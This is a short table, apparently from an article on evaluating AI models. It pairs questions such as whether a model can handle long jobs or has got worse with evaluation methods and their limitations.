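| Can it handle a long job? | An agent benchmark for the result, and live sessions for how it responds to corrections | Users may approve work they haven't checked |
| Has the service got worse? | Detailed user reports, followed by offline tests to find the cause | Users' standards also change |
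| Will a new version misbehave? | Replies to stored real conversations before release | Rare failures and long conversations are hard to cover |
| Is its open-ended work any good? | Blind review by experts | It is slow, and experts disagree |
| Does it help people achieve more? | A randomised experiment with and without the model | The model may be out of date before the results appear |
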